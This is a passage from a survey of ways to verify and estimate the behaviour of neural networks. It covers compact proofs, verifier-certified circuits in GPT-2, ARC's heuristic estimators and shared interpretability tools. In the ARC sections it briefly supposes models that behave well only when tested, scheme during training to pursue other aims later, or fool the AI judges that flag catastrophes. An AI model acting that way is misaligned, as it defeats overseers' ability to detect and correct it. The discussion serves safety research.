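Gross told Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the project began as a way to prove things about networks and became a way to grade explanations because proofs were so hard to get. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method this way, treating a tight bound as evidence that an explanation is accurate and a short proof as evidence that it is simple. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to settle a disagreement between published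 explanations of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a group. The paper turned its own explanation and an earlier one into proofs, compared the bounds, and concluded that the earlier one did not fully explain the networks.

Bounds on average accuracy are limited as guarantees of safety. A network with a proven accuracy of 95.3% could still fail on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the theorem does not identify which ones. When Filan raised this in the interview, Gross replied that the same strategies could be used to give more weight to the inputs people worry about, or to try to prove that no input fails, but that the bounds might be much worse.

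### Why noise defeats the method

The last row of the table shows what usually goes wrong. Gross and colleagues had a good explanation of the main pattern in the network's matrices, but the matrices also contain small leftover values with no apparent pattern. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to cover the worst case for anything left uncalculated, including the case where they all add up.

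If 1,000 independent errors of 0.01 are each equally likely to be positive or negative, their total will typically be about 0.3, but it could be as large as 10. Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. Their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof showed nothing. They could have found the real error by multiplying the matrices out, but the proof was meant to avoid that work. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why the errors stay small.

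Large networks make this worse because they have more layers and because much of their apparent noise has a function. Gross told Filan that activity irrelevant to one task may be essential to another, so developers can't simply train it away. Still, as of March 2025, Gross had not found anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs.

Someone also had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this step with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one shared list of features. In principle, anyone who has trained a crosscoder can turn it into a proof. First they calculate how well the model would do if the crosscoder were exactly right. Then they limit how far it can be wrong, one layer at a time:

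error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from this layer.

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 in every layer, ten layers could multiply an early error by 1,024.

Much of the new error comes from features that interact. The proof takes little computation if we can work out each feature's effect separately and add the results. But suppose a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and one feature contributes 3 to that input while another contributes −2. Separately the features produce outputs of 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but together they produce 1.

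The paper tested these ideas mainly on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The proof gives a useful bound within a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model. Penalizing the interactions while training the crosscoder also reduced them. The strongest feature at each neuron then accounted for about 60% of the total contribution from features, up from 30%, and the crosscoder reproduced the model's activations almost as well as before.

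### Circuits that provably match the network

Other researchers use neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove that no input in a given set leads to a forbidden output. Many verifiers do this by calculating the range each value in the network can fall in. If x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 3, then 2x − y must be between −1 and 4. A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs at once by repeating this layer by layer.

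The ranges can become much too wide, for the same reason that Gross and colleagues' bounds did. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a simple range calculation that treats the two terms as unrelated gives anything from −1 to 1. Better verifiers track some of these relationships, but tracking all of them quickly requires too much computation.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan used a verifier to find circuits. Their circuits have to match the full network on every input within a small distance of certain examples, which for images means every slight change to the pixels. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit C input-robust if, for every such input z,

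|C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ,

where G is the full network and δ is a chosen tolerance. The parts outside the circuit stay fixed at some value, such as zero. To check the condition, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and ask the verifier to limit the difference between their outputs. In a related test, the input stays the same and the parts outside the circuit can take any values that they could have on a whole range of inputs. This deals with the worry that a circuit passes only because of the particular activity that researchers patched in.

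Their search starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove that the circuit matches. They compared this with the same search using ordinary sampling, on four image-recognition networks:

| Images | Circuits from sampling that were robust | Average parts: sampling | Average parts: proof | Average search time with proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
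| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the circuits from the proof-based search were robust, because the search required it, and they were only slightly larger. Sampling took less than a second.

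Hadad and colleagues also proved that removing parts one at a time leaves a circuit with no smaller matching circuit inside it, if adding parts to a matching circuit never stops it from matching. They give conditions under which this is true. A completely different circuit might still be smaller, though in some runs they could prove that theirs was the smallest possible.

These methods depend on the verifier, and current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that Gross's and Hadad's groups both work on small models for this reason. It also notes that the methods certify how a model or a circuit behaves but do not show that the circuit is the only correct one.

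### Two heads from the Mary and John circuit

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to GPT-2 small. They studied two of the heads that detect the repeated name in Wang and colleagues' circuit, heads 1 and 10 of the first layer. They asked whether each head would still attend most to the same token after a slight change to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the network.

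On 60 sentences with a repeated name, they allowed every number in the embeddings to move by up to 0.0005. They proved that head 10's main target stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for head 1 in only one. When they raised the limit to 0.001, they could still prove it for head 10 in 95% of the sentences, and at 0.002 they could not prove it for either head in any sentence. A missing proof doesn't show that the head's attention would change, because the method may be too cautious. But the difference between the heads is large, and Wang and colleagues' tests did not measure it.

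These theorems are unusual because they are about the inside of a real language model, but they cover very little. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest input with a different token, so the neighbourhood around each sentence contains no other sentence.

Zhang and colleagues also report results for deeper layers and for whole models, including a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. They describe all their certificates as sound, but for the deeper results they estimate part of the error by sampling and then multiply it by a safety factor. They found no counterexamples in 450 tests, which is reassuring, but a sampled estimate can miss the worst case. I would count only the first-layer results as proofs in the ordinary sense.

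### Rebuilding a model so that it can be checked

Somani proved the most detailed theorem about a circuit in a network the size of GPT-2 small, but had to change the network to do so. The circuit's task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it.

Somani first tried to find an exact circuit in a trained model, choosing circuits on 768 prompts and testing them on 512 new ones. A circuit with 17 connections got one of the new prompts wrong. For a similar task with brackets, a circuit got all 512 right, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it did little to narrow down where the computation happens.

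So Somani built a circuit instead. The model already had simpler attention and neurons than GPT-2, and Somani had removed its normalization steps, whose division and square roots are hard for a solver to handle. Removing them made the model only slightly worse at predicting text. Somani then replaced two attention heads with short programs that use the tokens and their positions to compute where to attend.

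After Somani retrained the whole model, it chose the right quotation mark on every prompt even with both programs removed, so it could work around them. The model had a backup route even before retraining, when it got 1,256 of 1,280 prompts right without those two heads. Somani therefore adjusted only the weights that carry the programs' output and froze the rest, so that training could not create any new way around the programs.

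The final circuit has three connections. It runs from the embeddings to the first layer's MLP, then to one of the program heads, then to the output. For a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, Somani proved that:

- the circuit always chooses the mark that a simple reference program would choose;
- its choice does not depend on the text inside the quotation;
- deleting any one of the connections gives the wrong mark on 640 of the prompts;
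- no change of up to 0.01 in each of the circuit's final activations can alter its choice.

A computer could prove the first three claims by trying every prompt. The last covers infinitely many possible activations, but it has a simple proof. The score for each mark is a weighted sum of the final activations. If each activation moves by at most ε, the right mark's lead over the wrong one can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. The choice is therefore safe exactly when the original lead is larger than that. On the least secure prompt, the circuit could tolerate changes of up to 0.015 in each activation. The checks took 67 seconds in total.

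Somani acknowledges several limits to these proofs. They concern an altered model, not the one that training produced, and Somani kept an example from outside the list on which the circuit fails. The proofs use exact fractions, while a computer running the model rounds its numbers, though the difference was tiny in tests. They also describe the circuit with everything else switched off. The full model still has the backup route, so it gets 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right even with the program heads removed. The proofs therefore establish that the circuit needs this connection, but the same claim about the full model would be false on most of the list.

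Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". That could be practical for developers willing to change their models, but it is less useful to an auditor who has to examine a model as it is.

The same methods can also refute an explanation. In a separate experiment, Somani had a program that agreed with a quotation circuit on every example in a data set. A solver compared the program with a simplified network that stood in for the circuit, and found that they disagreed on the input of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark.

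### Limits on the error of a replacement network

Ladner and Althoff try to prove how closely a replacement network matches the model, even for inputs chosen to make it fail.

They begin with a sentence and several paraphrases of it. For each version, they record the model's activations at a particular word in a particular layer. Then they take the smallest box H that contains all of these recordings. A sparse autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on H if, for every h in the box,

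every entry of h − SAE(h) is between −δ and δ.

For a transcoder, the same condition applies to MLP(h) − TC(h). By this definition, a replacement network is faithful if δ is small enough, but Ladner and Althoff don't say how small. They use a verifier to find an upper bound on the smallest possible δ, and they search for bad cases to find a lower bound.

They also measured how much the most active features could change within the box. For each sentence they took the 20 most active features and searched the box for a point where as few of them as possible remained in the top 20. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either list. If 10 of the 20 remain, for example, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. These are some of the averages across layers:

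| Model and replacement network | One word replaced by a synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence rewritten by an AI model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

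The real worst cases could be even lower, since a search may miss them. For a sparse autoencoder in GPT-2's sixth layer, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would remain everywhere in the box.

These figures are easy to misread because the search finds points that mix activations from different paraphrases, and these points may not correspond to any sentence. In one example, a request about how to "culture a sample", the biology features disappear from the top of the list. The paraphrase changes "someone" to "somebody", but the features disappear at a point the search found inside the box, not necessarily at the paraphrase itself.

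The model's own prediction may also change when someone paraphrases a sentence, as Ladner and Althoff point out. GPT-2 predicted a different next word for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word. A faithful replacement network should show different features in such cases. But a network that always showed the same features would get a perfect overlap score despite being useless, so overlap means little without a limit on δ.

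Those limits are not very encouraging so far. Ladner and Althoff proved that the sparse autoencoder's error in one early layer of GPT-2 stays below 1, which is about how much paraphrasing changes the model's own activations. In later layers the error grows so large that they doubt the features mean much. The errors that the search actually found grow as well, so the verifier isn't the cause.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the sixth-layer autoencoder to keep its error small throughout the box. This reduced the proven limit on the error by about 90%, and the new version used fewer features at a time. But the typical limit was still about 50, while the boxes typically extended only about 0.7 from their centre. Even a perfectly faithful replacement network might have no feature for what an auditor needs to see.

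### How far the proofs reach

The largest model in this work is Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on the error of a replacement network in one of its layers at a time, for inputs near particular sentences. Gross and colleagues' theorems have the widest coverage, since they apply to a whole network and all of its possible inputs, but that network has only about 8,300 weights. Somani proved the most about a single circuit, but in a rebuilt model and for 1,280 prompts. None of them has proved how an unmodified language model of useful size carries out a task on an open-ended range of inputs.

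One obstacle is that worst-case errors grow from layer to layer much faster than real errors do. Ladner and Althoff hope to avoid this by verifying each block of the model separately and joining the results. This works only if every possible output of one block falls inside the box of inputs assumed for the next, much as one lemma has to establish what the next one assumes. The boxes are currently too small. In their example layer of GPT-2, the box would have to be about five times larger, and a larger box loosens the error bounds. They suggest using more computing time, adjusting the boxes, or retraining parts of the model so that its activations vary less.

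Better verifiers would help with all of this, but they would not provide a way to express "this model is honest" as a claim that can be proved. Gross and colleagues suggest a different way around the problem of noise, which is to argue about what typically happens rather than about the worst case. That would give up the certainty of a proof, but it might work for networks where a proof is infeasible.

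## What could stand in for proof when a network is too large?

A proof about a large network has to allow for the worst case, in which thousands of small leftover errors all add up in the same direction. Someone who wants only a best estimate can assume that the errors mostly cancel, unless they have reason to think otherwise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, is trying to turn this reasoning into a procedure a computer can carry out.

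*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a procedure called a heuristic estimator. It takes a precisely defined quantity, such as the share of inputs on which a network gives a certain output, and a set of arguments about that quantity, and returns a best guess of its value. Unlike a proof checker, which leaves a question open until somebody finds a proof, an estimator gives a number even without any arguments, and new arguments can change that number.

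### Assuming no connection until someone finds one

Suppose two units in a network each fire on 10% of inputs, and nobody knows how they are related. The presumption of independence means treating them as unrelated for now. Since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the first estimate is that they fire together on 1% of inputs.

Then someone points out that both units take input from the same earlier unit, which is on for 20% of inputs. Each of the two fires on half of those inputs and on no others. Within that 20% they still seem unrelated, so the estimate of how often both fire together becomes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%.

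Later, someone else notices that when the earlier unit is on, one of the two fires only if a certain number is positive, and the other only if that number is negative. They can never fire together, so the estimate drops to 0.

Mathematicians often reason about conjectures they can't prove by assuming that quantities are unrelated unless they know of a connection. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If whether x is prime is unrelated to whether x + 2 is prime, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2. Correcting for known connections between x and x + 2 raises that estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning at first predicts just as many pairs that differ by 1, but that estimate has to be revised because one number in each pair is even, which leaves only 2 and 3.

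Some revisions are much harder to predict. Christiano and colleagues show that the presumption of independence gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The equation has none, because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one. The estimate was based on chance and left out patterns that nobody had noticed.

### Passing an estimate through a layer

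To apply this to a network, ARC starts with a description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any particular input. A simple description consists of the average of each value, μ, and the covariances, Σ, which measure how much pairs of values rise and fall together. When a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W,

new averages = Wμ, and new covariances = WΣWᵀ.

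This step is exact. For example, let x and y be independent inputs, each with average 0 and variance 1, and let the layer compute a = x + y and b = x. Then a has variance 2, b has variance 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share x.

Next, a typical layer replaces negative numbers with zero. The new averages depend on the full distributions of a and b, so the method assumes that both are Gaussian (bell-shaped). For a Gaussian with average 0 and standard deviation σ, the new average is about 0.4σ, which gives 0.56 for a and 0.40 for b. The results are no longer Gaussian, since half of them are exactly zero, but the next layer adds many of them together. In a wide network with random weights, these sums are close to Gaussian again.

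The approximation fails when the important pattern involves more than two values. Let A and B each be +1 or −1 at random, and let C = AB. Every pair of these three values has a covariance of 0, so the method estimates that the product ABC averages 0, but it is always 1. To detect such patterns, the method has to track higher-order cumulants, which measure relationships among three or more values that the pairs don't account for. The computation required grows quickly, since a layer of 256 units has about 33,000 pairs and 2.8 million triples.

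Tracking only the relationships that seem important saves work but can produce nonsense. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, X and Y have covariance 0.9, and so do Y and Z. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z and the method sets it to 0, then

average of (X − 2Y + Z)² = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2.

A square can't have a negative average. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the answer positive. But Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair for higher-order relationships that didn't take exponentially more computing.

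### What a good estimator would have to satisfy

They propose six conditions:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- If someone supplies a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate of X is at least 0, whatever other arguments people add.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
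- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

They knew of no estimator that met all six conditions, and they could state the ones about irrelevance and independence only informally. Their own method of passing cumulants through a network fails the third, as the −1.2 shows. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores another condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was 5 too low, it should already have added 5.

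### Rare behaviour

The usual way to estimate how often a model does something is to run it on random inputs and count. This works well for common behaviour. But if a model does something disastrous on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing it.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million.

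The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Three million samples would probably reveal a mistake that large, but probably not a weaker connection that raised the probability to one in a billion.

ARC also wants an estimator never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose an estimator uses the known structure of a network to estimate an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs that someone tries. Anyone going by the sample would guess that the network always outputs 1. ARC would have the estimator count those hundred inputs but keep its estimate of 0 for the rest until someone explains the pattern. That seems perverse for an ordinary program, but it makes more sense for a model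 that might behave well only when people are testing it.

### A comparison on random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, compared the two approaches by using each to estimate the average output of MLPs with random weights and random Gaussian inputs. They ran about 17 billion samples to get the right answers for comparison.

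In networks with 256 units per layer, Wu and colleagues' best methods were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and usually 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, the methods did worse than sampling once they tracked relationships among four values at a time. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed depth, a version of their method beats sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width when the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments used the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

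For rare behaviour, the researchers estimated how often a value near the end of a four-layer network exceeded a threshold, allowing about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. The new method's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, about 1 in 570,000. It continued to beat the alternatives they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

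These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In practice the method is often slower than sampling, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to code that nobody has seriously optimized. The more important limitation is that the networks were untrained, so they did nothing useful and had no learned structure for the method to miss. ARC had earlier found that methods using a model's internals could beat naive sampling, according to the summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, but then moved to random networks because they are simpler.

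### Does every striking pattern have an explanation?

In a trained network, particular high-order relationships can matter a great deal, and the current method would miss them. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which ones to track. A separate algorithm would build this advice as the network trains. The advice could be as large and unreadable as the network, since only the estimator has to use it. ARC conjectures that, with the right advice, such an estimator can always do at least as well as sampling.

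This assumes that suitable advice exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a version of this idea as a precise conjecture about circuits.

Suppose a circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits and never gives two inputs the same output. It would be surprising if no input ending in n zeros gave an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ended in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such cases. The probability of none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴. But a circuit that flips every bit has this property, because it turns the final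 zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a reasonably short piece of advice, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The program can accept some circuits that lack the property, so its acceptance is weaker than a proof. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. That equality would mean, roughly, that every puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none.

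Hilton explains that the principle does not cover every small oddity. Among a thousand statements that each have a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true for no particular reason.

The exact conjecture is about circuits, but *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version based on random neural networks. The conjecture matters for interpretability because trained language models also show a striking regularity: they predict text far better than networks with random weights. If such regularities can occur for no reason, there may be no advice to find. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

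Even if the conjecture is true, the explanation could be too hard to find. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations exist but puts the chance that finding them is tractable at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Obstacles in trained networks

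ARC researcher Michael Winer describes several obstacles, including deliberate scrambling, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. Someone could in principle scramble a network's weights this way, which would make studying the finished network hopeless. This is partly why ARC wants to record structure as it appears during training.

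Real inputs are another difficulty. The experiments used inputs with a known mathematical distribution, but nobody has a formula for what people will ask a chatbot. Winer would estimate the distribution of real inputs from samples and reserve the stricter methods for the model, because the model, unlike nature, may have been shaped by training to fool people.

Winer also concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate. The closest work may be on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, where ARC has reported substantial but incomplete progress.

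*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a problem that more computing power might not solve. Suppose a model is scheming by behaving well during training to pursue other aims later. An explanation of its good performance could leave out the scheming, because the scheming contributes nothing to that performance. The method would have to explain the scheming without wasting effort on countless irrelevant details. In a 2026 comment, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that most of the post's questions now have clearer answers.

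To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, people must also define what counts as one. ARC imagines having a group of AI models judge outputs, but accepts that a smarter model could fool them. If it did, a very low estimate would mean only that the judges would rarely flag an output as catastrophic.

### Would it work like a proof assistant?

An estimator could share some of the features that let strangers work together in Lean. The program would be public, anyone could submit an argument, and anyone could rerun the program and get the same number. A valid proof about the quantity would also limit how much later arguments could change the estimate.

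But adding a true argument can make an estimate worse, whereas adding a correct lemma in Lean never makes a proved theorem less certain. In the example of the two units, the first argument was true but moved the estimate from 1% to 5% when the right answer was 0. This can happen by accident, but someone who wanted to mislead people could also choose true arguments that all moved the estimate in the same direction.

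Letting two opposing debaters choose the arguments doesn't necessarily help. Christiano and colleagues prove this with an infinite sum, but a finite example shows the problem. Suppose 100 hidden numbers are +2 and 200 are −1, so their total is 0. The estimator treats each number as 0 until someone reveals it. One debater reveals a +2 each turn and the other a −1. After 100 turns each, the estimate is +100, although both debaters have told the truth. It returns to 0 only when someone reveals the remaining 100 numbers, which are all −1.

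Unlike Lean's users, people who rely on these arguments therefore need to know how someone chose them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that cherry-picking causes serious trouble only for badly behaved quantities, but could not say exactly which ones those are.

There is also nothing like Lean's kernel to certify the result. ARC does not require the estimator to check that its advice is accurate. Suppose a training process tries many random networks and keeps one that behaves unusually by chance. An algorithm that tracks the process could supply this fact as advice, but there might be no short proof of it, so the estimator would have to use the advice without checking it. Advice could also state the answer outright. To prevent this, ARC's version of the problem tests the estimator on randomly chosen situations, too many for the advice to list every answer.

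Without a kernel, the natural check is to compare estimates with samples. Wu and colleagues could do this because their networks were small and took little compute to run. For a large model and a one-in-a-trillion failure, nobody could run enough samples, so people would have to trust the estimator because it had been right about more common events. That record would be weak evidence if the rare failure came from a mechanism that wasn't involved in the common events.

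## Can the study of one model be divided among many people?

A full account of a large model would need thousands of claims about its parts, more than any one person could establish. Mathematicians faced the same problem when classifying the finite simple groups, and they split the proof into lemmas. To divide the study of a model in the same way, researchers would need parts they can study separately and results they can combine.

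### Where would anyone cut?

People could divide a language model by layer or by task, but neither way gives them separate pieces. The circuit for the Mary and John sentence runs from the first layer of GPT-2 small almost to the last. Someone assigned to one layer would see part of that task and parts of many others. If each person took one task, several would study the same attention heads, because heads do different jobs in different sentences.

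Superposition also makes it hard to see which parts work together. Suppose one feature is active on French text and writes along the direction (1, 0), while another responds to Python loops and reads along (0.6, 0.8). The connection between them has strength 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, which looks substantial even though French text and Python loops rarely occur together. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, discusses these "interference weights", which make two parts look related when neither affects the other on real text. Researchers therefore can't find natural boundaries just by looking for weak connections.

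Parts can also take over from one another, as the backup heads do when researchers remove the name movers. Somani found a more persistent case in a model with only about 8,000 parameters. Somani replaced some attention heads with short programs and retrained the model, which recovered its performance by working around the programs. When Somani changed the training to make the replaced heads matter, the computation moved to a later head, which Somani also had to replace. Anyone who had already explained that later head would have had to start again because of a change to an earlier one.

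Neurons may be better units for dividing the work than heads and layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Using neurons could make the work easier to share, since everyone who studies a model has the same neurons, whereas learned features depend on which replacement network somebody trained. But a neuron that responds to several unrelated things may still need several explanations.

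### Fifty explanations that each hold 98% of the time

Even with good boundaries, people would have to combine their results. Proved lemmas can be combined without losing certainty. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses tens of thousands of other theorems, and its conclusion is as certain as if it used only two.

Explanations that are only usually right don't combine like this. If 50 of them each hold on 98% of inputs, and their failures are independent, the share of inputs on which all 50 hold is

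0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

If all 50 explanations fail on the same 2% of inputs, they all hold on the other 98%. If each fails on a different 2%, there is no input on which all 50 hold. Someone who knows only the separate scores can't rule out that last case, so the scores don't guarantee that the explanations hold together on any input. To guarantee that all 50 hold on at least 95% of inputs, each would have to hold on 99.9%.

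A failure in one part may not change the final answer if later parts make little use of that part. But the whole account can be wrong even when every part is right. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which an AI system learns from answers it has assembled from several smaller predictions. Even perfect predictions give wrong answers if the rule for combining them is wrong.

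One remedy is for everyone to test their explanation on the same 10,000 inputs and record which ones it fails on. Each of the 50 lists would have 200 entries. If the lists together contain 3,000 different inputs, then all 50 explanations held on the other 7,000, and nobody has to assume that the failures are independent. This provides evidence about the whole account, though only from a sample.

Researchers would first have to agree on how to test, because their choices currently affect the results a great deal. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the name circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, taking every setting from a published implementation. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement of the kind that the EU's AI Act requires in technical documentation. Fewer than half the combinations produced a statement. Among those that did, 73.2%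 of pairs gave different statements, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Careful researchers may never choose some of these combinations, even though each setting is defensible alone. Still, two teams that each mapped half a model with their own preferred settings could easily produce halves that don't match.

If other people will build on an explanation of one part of a model, the explanation also has to cover that part's mistakes, because the next part receives the first part's output whether it is right or wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that hand-built circuits, and those from most automated methods, reproduce a model's correct answers much better than its particular wrong ones.

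Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a model block by block, which would replace percentages with limits that always hold. People working on block 2 would need to know what range block 1's outputs stay within, but not how anyone had proved it.

But these ranges would keep changing. Suppose the first team proves that the outputs of block 1 stay between −3 and 3, but the second team's proof for block 2 covers only inputs between −2 and 2. Either the first team has to prove a tighter limit, or the second has to cover a wider range. Covering a wider range may also widen the range of block 2's outputs, which may then exceed what the proof for block 3 covers. A tighter limit on one block, on the other hand, makes the next block easier. Still, the teams could not work as independently as people who have agreed on a list of lemmas. Even if every block did fit, the result would cover only one sentence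 and its close variants.

### Tools and records that people already share

Researchers share a good deal of their material. Neuronpedia (2026), an open-source website for exploring the insides of models, has more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data. It covers 40 models, up from 11 in March 2025, and people can search 50 million of its features and similar items. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and several university groups have put results there.

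Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes an early experiment in dividing up the work through a computer game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in 2024 because it served only one narrow research question.

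Many of the features on the site come from replacement networks that few outsiders could afford to train. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Making them required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. A shared set lets people discuss the same features, even though training a new set can produce different ones. It also lets strangers test one another's tools. Ladner and Althoff ran all their experiments on replacement networks that other people had published.

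Other people have also extended the open tools for tracing circuits. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes an addition by OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, that produces graphs showing which features made one position attend to another. Anthropic's original attribution graphs took the attention patterns as given. The new graphs are available for one small model. Meta researchers have trained transcoders that work with the tools, and a newcomer with a background in the physical sciences wrote a program that looks for recurring patterns in the graphs.

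None of this is yet a common record of what researchers have established. Neuronpedia's Interpretability Explorer, which anyone can add to, groups papers, tools and replications by topic but does not record which claims depend on which. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a platform that would record these dependencies. People would post replications, criticisms and failed experiments that don't fit into papers, and the platform would list the evidence, assumptions and other claims behind each claim. If somebody showed that an assumption was false, the platform would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them.

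Lan and colleagues have not built the platform or recruited its users. They note that researchers get little credit for checking a small part of someone else's paper, and they hope public profiles of people's reviews will help. A more basic difference from Lean is that software can list a formal proof's dependencies, because the proof contains them. On this platform, people or AI agents would have to work out what each claim assumes, and they might miss an assumption that turns out to be false.

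### What a blueprint would have to contain

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) comes closest to a blueprint for explaining a model. It attaches to each part of the model a hypothesis about what that part does and the evidence for that hypothesis, and it requires separate explanations of how the parts combine. For example, if one part computes a risk from a patient's age and another computes a risk from blood pressure, the model might add the two numbers or multiply them, and explaining each part won't show which. A complete explanation has to cover every part and every combination, up to the output of the whole model.

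Merry and colleagues fully explained PREDICT, a statistical model that doctors in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of heart disease. PREDICT is far simpler than a language model, where the same part can do several jobs and most explanations are approximate. An entry in a blueprint for a language model would therefore need more detail. The table shows what an entry for the name mover heads might look like.

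| What the entry states | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Exact model and part | GPT-2 small, three attention heads near the end |
| Inputs covered | Sentences from 15 templates |
| What the part relies on | Earlier heads that steer attention away from the repeated name |
| What it does | Copies the name it attends to into the answer |
| How to test it | Replace each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names, and measure the change in the gap between the two names' scores |
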